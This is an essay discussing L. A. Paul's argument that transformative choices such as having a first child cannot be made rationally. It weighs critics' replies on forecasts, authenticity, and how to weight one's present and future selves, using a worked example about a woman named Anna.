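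Paul argues that this woman can't choose by comparing life as a human with life as a vampire, because she can imagine only the first. Her friends' enthusiasm is hard to use as evidence, since they now have the preferences of vampires. One neighbour, a vegetarian Buddhist, was bitten without her consent and now loves being a vampire too, but that doesn't show that the person she used to be would have approved.

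A choice can involve one of these problems without the other. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit some people love and others find disgusting, can't know whether they would enjoy it more than pineapple. But tasting it won't change what they care about in life, so they may as well try it. People's priorities can also change over the years without any radically new experience. Paul is most interested in choices that involve both problems, and her main real-life example is having a first child.

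Under decision theory, the standard formal account of rational choice, Anna would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If she thought having a child would give her a 70% chance of a life worth 8 to her and a 30% chance of a life worth 4, that option would score 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4, or 6.8. She would then compare this with the score for staying childless.

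Paul doubts that Anna can come up with the 8 and the 4. Applied to Anna, the argument in Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) goes roughly like this:

1. Anna wants to choose by what it would be like for her to have a child.
2. Having a first child is unlike anything she has experienced, so she can't know beforehand what it would be like.
3. If she doesn't know what it would be like, she can't rationally put even an approximate value on it.
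4. Without that value, she can't work out which option is better.
5. So she can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and she can't rationally choose to stay childless on it either.

Step 2 draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows everything science can teach about colour. When she leaves and first sees red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Paul thinks that childless people are in Mary's position. Babysitting can teach them how to hold a baby or change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of their own. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), an exchange on a statistics blog, Paul accepts that this is less clear for second and third children.

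Decision theorists have rules for people who don't know the probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that Anna can't use this rule either, because she would still need to know how bad each option's worst outcome is.

Even if Anna could fill in the values, she would still have to decide whose values to use. The philosopher Bykvist asks whether a prospective parent should rely on her present, career-driven values or the family-oriented values she expects to have.

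### Learning the value from other people

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject step 3 because they think people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a Mystery Closet. Thousands of customers have gone in, had an extremely rare experience and said they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent reason to think she would like it, and it would be silly of her to stay outside.

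Bad experiences work the same way. People who have never been tortured can be confident that they would hate it. Friedman (2015) points out in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* that people can rationally prefer not to be eaten by a shark without ever having encountered one.

People can learn about a new experience from ones that are only partly similar. A nursery teacher who loves looking after children and doesn't mind the mess has some reason to expect to enjoy parenthood. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Elizabeth Harman argues that even a woman who can't imagine motherhood can decide rationally whether to have a child by relying on what others report about its value. In *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), the psychologist Paul Bloom also disagrees with L. A. Paul about how far data on other people should guide such choices.

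Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out using decision theory for far too many choices. Accepting a first date has some small chance of leading to parenthood. If nobody could put a value on parenthood, decision theory couldn't help anyone decide whether to go on the date.

These examples refute step 3 as a general rule. But unlike the closet's customers, parents don't all agree. In her later work, Paul concentrates on choices where the stakes are high and people's reactions vary widely. Dougherty and colleagues accept that these choices are harder, but they attribute the difficulty to messy evidence. Suppose Mary reads that most people love durian and a minority find it disgusting, but not how large the minority is. She will struggle to decide whether to try it. If she knew the split was exactly 50:50, she could weigh the risk.

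A well-calibrated forecast would give Anna that kind of information by turning the conflicting reports of thousands of parents into probabilities. She could use these without knowing what it feels like to be any of those parents.

### Whether the data apply to Anna

One of Paul's answers is that other people's results may not apply to the person choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on work by the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural say so. A woman who might decline one doesn't know whether her own chance is 50%.

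A model that included data on epidurals would avoid this mistake. But some other unrecorded trait could always matter, so Anna can never be sure that she is similar enough to the people her forecast is based on. She faces the same uncertainty when she takes a medicine, though, and that is hardly a reason to ignore the results of drug trials.

In *Transformative Treatments* (2018), Paul and Healy imagine psychologists who randomly select students for a vampire's bite. Few of the students want to be vampires beforehand, but afterwards all the bitten students are delighted and none would go back. The experiment shows that the bite caused the change, but not whether it revealed a wish the students had all along or replaced their preferences with new ones. We know that it replaced them in this story because we know what vampires are, but researchers studying real events usually don't know which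 happened.

Their more realistic example is an economics course that makes students more selfish. The course may have helped them pursue what they had always wanted, or it may have indoctrinated them. Measuring the students' selfishness before and after the course would give the same numbers in both cases. Asking them wouldn't settle which happened, since an indoctrinated student may sincerely believe the course helped him pursue what he had always wanted.

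Anna would face this problem when reading her forecast. Suppose it correctly predicts that she would rate her life at 8 as a mother. That rating is good evidence about how to get what she wants now if motherhood would satisfy a wish she already has without realising it, but not if motherhood would give her new wishes and then satisfy those.

Paul and Healy go further, arguing that if an event replaces people's core preferences, those who didn't experience it are no longer a proper comparison group, because those who did have in effect become a new population. This seems too strong for forecasting. In a randomised experiment, the event still caused the difference in average life satisfaction between the groups, although the comparison can't show whether people are better off by the standards they had before.

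It is also unclear how often real events replace people's core preferences. The average changes in measured values after the life events studied are mostly modest, far smaller than the change in Paul's vampire example, and Paul accepts that parenthood doesn't transform everyone personally. But a questionnaire about security and adventure could easily miss the change that matters most to parents, their new love for a particular child.

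### Whether choosing by a forecast is inauthentic

Paul's other answer is about authenticity. The philosopher Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that she accepts that statistics could make a transformative choice rational, but she objects that people also want their choices to reflect who they are and their own understanding of what each life would be like.

Paul describes two women whose decisions she finds bizarre. Sally has always thought that a child would make her happy, but she decides against having one because she learns that staying childless would maximise her utility. Anne has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but she has one because she learns that doing so would maximise hers. According to Villiger (2024), in a review also called *Transformative Experience*, Paul's view implies that even someone who miraculously knew how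 much she would value an outcome couldn't choose it authentically without imagining it for herself. If that is right, better forecasting alone can't settle a transformative choice.

Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre. She learned from other parents' experience that she was probably wrong about what would make her happy, so she changed her mind. They think authenticity may require people to try to satisfy their own preferences, but it doesn't require them to use their imagination to find out how. Friedman similarly doubts that acting on a deep wish for a child could be inauthentic, wherever the wish came from.

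Paul's critics have the stronger argument. If Anna consults a forecast because she is afraid of being lonely at 70, her reason for asking is her own, even if the answer comes from a database. Still, many people seem to share Paul's feeling. The Stanford entry describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people chose between a partner who was a better match on paper and one who felt right. They strongly preferred the one who felt right and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. The study doesn't show that people choose better this way.

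Transformative outcomes may also be less uniquely hard to imagine than Paul thinks. Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is only mildly reassuring, since people aren't especially good at predicting either.

An AI-generated future self might give Anna both a forecast and something to imagine, but it would help only if what she imagined was roughly right. The avatars in the future-self trial described only lives that had turned out well. In another overview called *Transformative Experience*, Crockett (2026) connects the subject to AI by asking how far knowledge requires embodied experience, a question that becomes more pressing as people deal with agents that have no body. An avatar that talks about motherhood has never been a mother, but by Dougherty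 and colleagues' reasoning, its predictions could still be useful. Anna would need to know how often such predictions have come true.

### Weighing present and future selves

According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew deals with changed preferences in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) by treating a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group making a joint decision. Each self rates the options, and the chooser gives each self a weight and combines the ratings. Data on people who have had the experience can show how likely each future self is.

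Suppose Anna now rates having a child at 3 and staying childless at 6. If having a child changed her, her changed self would rate having a child at 9. These numbers are invented, and this version leaves out her past selves. Let p be the chance that she would change and w the weight she gives to her present self, so that her changed self gets a weight of 1 − w.

If she doesn't change, having a child is still worth 3. If she does change, it is worth 3w + 9(1 − w). Multiplying each of these by its probability and adding them gives

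3(1 − p) + p[3w + 9(1 − w)] = 3 + 6p(1 − w).

On this approach, Anna should have a child if the result is above 6. The table shows the result for different values of p and w.

| Weight on the present self (w) | 50% chance of changing | 80% chance of changing | Certain to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.25 | 6.60 | 7.50 |
| 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.40 | 6.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 4.20 | 4.50 |

Better prediction would improve Anna's estimate of p. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.25, learning that p is 0.8 rather than 0.5 would change the recommendation. But if she gives her present self a weight of 0.5 or more, having a child cannot score above 6, even if she is certain to change.

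Data don't determine w. A survey could show how much weight people usually give to their future selves, but not how much Anna should give to hers. She might weight each self by how long it will last, in which case the mother would count for far more, because she could be around for another 50 years. But the same rule would favour taking a pill that made her delighted with any life, which seems a good reason to reject the rule.

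The example also assumes that Anna's preferences would stay the same if she remained childless. But people's values change over time anyway, so a full calculation would need to forecast her preferences in that case too.

A more serious assumption is that the two selves use the same rating scale. Suppose motherhood would make Anna a more generous rater, so that her changed self's 9 equals only 6 on her present scale. Having a child would then score 3 + 3p(1 − w), which cannot exceed 6. Researchers studying response shift have a similar problem, but they can at least ask people to rate the same list of things. A common measure is harder to find for two selves who disagree about what makes a life good.

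Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales. In a 2022 reply, Paul questions whether such different selves can be meaningfully compared. She also objects that Pettigrew has people treat their future selves like third parties, even though Anna would have to live as the person she becomes. Paul's point about comparisons is hard to answer, but if Anna can't compare the two selves' ratings at all, it is hard to see how her future preferences could count in her decision.

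### "I'll be glad I did it"

Anna could avoid these calculations by asking only whether she would endorse her choice afterwards. But even if a model correctly predicts a 95% chance that she will be glad she had a child, it may not follow that she should have one.

People often choose something because they expect to be glad they did, and this reasoning often works. Someone who doesn't feel like going for a run may know that she will be glad she went. But in a 2009 article on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, Harman argued that it can fail even when the prediction is true and the gladness is reasonable. A girl who has a baby at 15 may love her son ten years later and be unable to wish that she had waited, because then he wouldn't exist, but this doesn't show that having a baby at 15 was a good idea.

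Parents of a deaf baby face a similar difficulty when they decide whether the child should have a cochlear implant, a device that can give some deaf people a sense of sound. The Stanford entry points out that the parents will come to love the particular person their child becomes, whichever they choose. If they would be glad either way, knowing that can't help them decide.

Anna should therefore ask for two forecasts, one for having a child and one for staying childless. If she would probably be equally glad either way, she has no reason to prefer either option on that basis. If she would be glad in one case and sorry in the other, the forecasts can help her choose, as long as she would be judging by roughly the values she has now. The runner can trust her prediction because a run doesn't change what she cares about, but the woman with the vampire's offer can't trust hers, because becoming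 a vampire would.

The same difficulty affects governments that try to steer people's choices for their own good. One test of such policies is whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, argue that this test gives no definite answer for certain decisions. If a government persuaded Anna to have a child, she might approve once she became a mother, but she might have been just as content if it had not intervened.

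People can also be glad because their preferences have adapted to their circumstances, as sceptics suspect when disabled people report being content. A mother who can't find a nursery place and stops wanting a career may have discovered that she prefers being at home, or she may have given up on something she couldn't have. Paul and Healy list adaptation, rationalisation and the wish to avoid regret among the possible explanations for the new preferences people report after an event.

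It would help to see what she does when the lost option returns. If someone offers her a nursery place and a good job and she turns them down, her new preference is probably more than resignation. Her refusal wouldn't be conclusive, because resignation can become a habit after enough years.

But Anna shouldn't dismiss every preference that circumstances have shaped. Her present love of adventure has causes too, perhaps including childless friends and a job that lets her travel. Arvan notes that an adapted preference can be rational for someone in a situation such as sudden poverty, even if they would have been better off never being in it. Since neither Anna's present nor her future preferences are neutral, it makes more sense for her to ask which ones she would keep if she had more options and knew more about each.

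### Growing into new values, or choosing to find out

The philosopher Agnes Callard argued in 2018 that people often work towards new values gradually, rather than changing in a single moment of choice. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur may at first have little idea what she is supposed to be tasting. She keeps trying because she expects to find something worth appreciating. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning they are provisional and aim at a value the person can't yet fully grasp. She thinks becoming a parent is less abrupt than Paul suggests, because many people spend a long time thinking and learning about it beforehand.

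Callard's view fits the finding that future parents already differ from other people, although selection could produce the same pattern without anyone working towards new values. On this view, Anna could look after her sister's baby more often and see whether she starts to care about what parents care about.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose 2006 work on big decisions came before Paul's, suggests making such decisions less abrupt and easier to reverse, for example by living together before marrying. Anna's brother could likewise spend six months abroad before he emigrates. But nobody can have a child of their own on a trial basis. Callard's account also doesn't settle which values Anna should work towards, since she could aspire to be a devoted mother or a great mountaineer.

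Paul's own solution is for Anna to ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. She can answer that even if she doesn't know whether she would enjoy motherhood. Paul thinks a choice made for this reason can be both rational and authentic. An accurate forecast wouldn't spoil the discovery, because Anna could know that she would rate her life at 7.5 and still not know what that life would feel like.

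Villiger reports that this solution won little support. Paul argues that the unknown experience of parenthood could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything Anna knows. If so, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. Curiosity also helps little when both options would transform the person choosing, as in a choice between having a child and joining a religious order.

A wish for self-discovery also seems a poor reason to create another person. Paul could reply, as the Stanford entry suggests, that this is a moral objection and would apply equally to having a child for one's own happiness. That reply is fair, but it doesn't make either reason a good one.

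### What a forecast could settle

An accurate forecast could help a lot with one of Paul's two problems, that Anna doesn't know how good or bad parenthood would be for her. It couldn't show her what parenthood is like, but the Mystery Closet suggests that she can choose sensibly without knowing that. The forecast would have to be based on people who resemble her in the ways that matter and give her the range of likely outcomes as well as the average.

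An accurate forecast could do much less about the other problem, that having a child may change the preferences by which Anna judges it. The forecast could estimate how likely she is to change and in what direction, and sometimes that would be enough to settle the choice. Suppose she now rates having a child at 7 and remaining childless at 6, and her changed self would rate having a child at 9. Having a child would then rate higher however she weighted the two selves. If she now rated having a child at 3 and her changed self would rate it at only 5, remaining childless would rate higher under any weighting.

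But if she rated it at 3 and her changed self would rate it at 9, the two selves would disagree about which option was better. A perfect forecast would make this conflict clearer without resolving it. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when a person's other reasons don't settle a choice, she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to take it. If Chang is right, Anna can't learn from a forecast how much weight to give the preferences of the mother she might become, because deciding that is part of making the choice.
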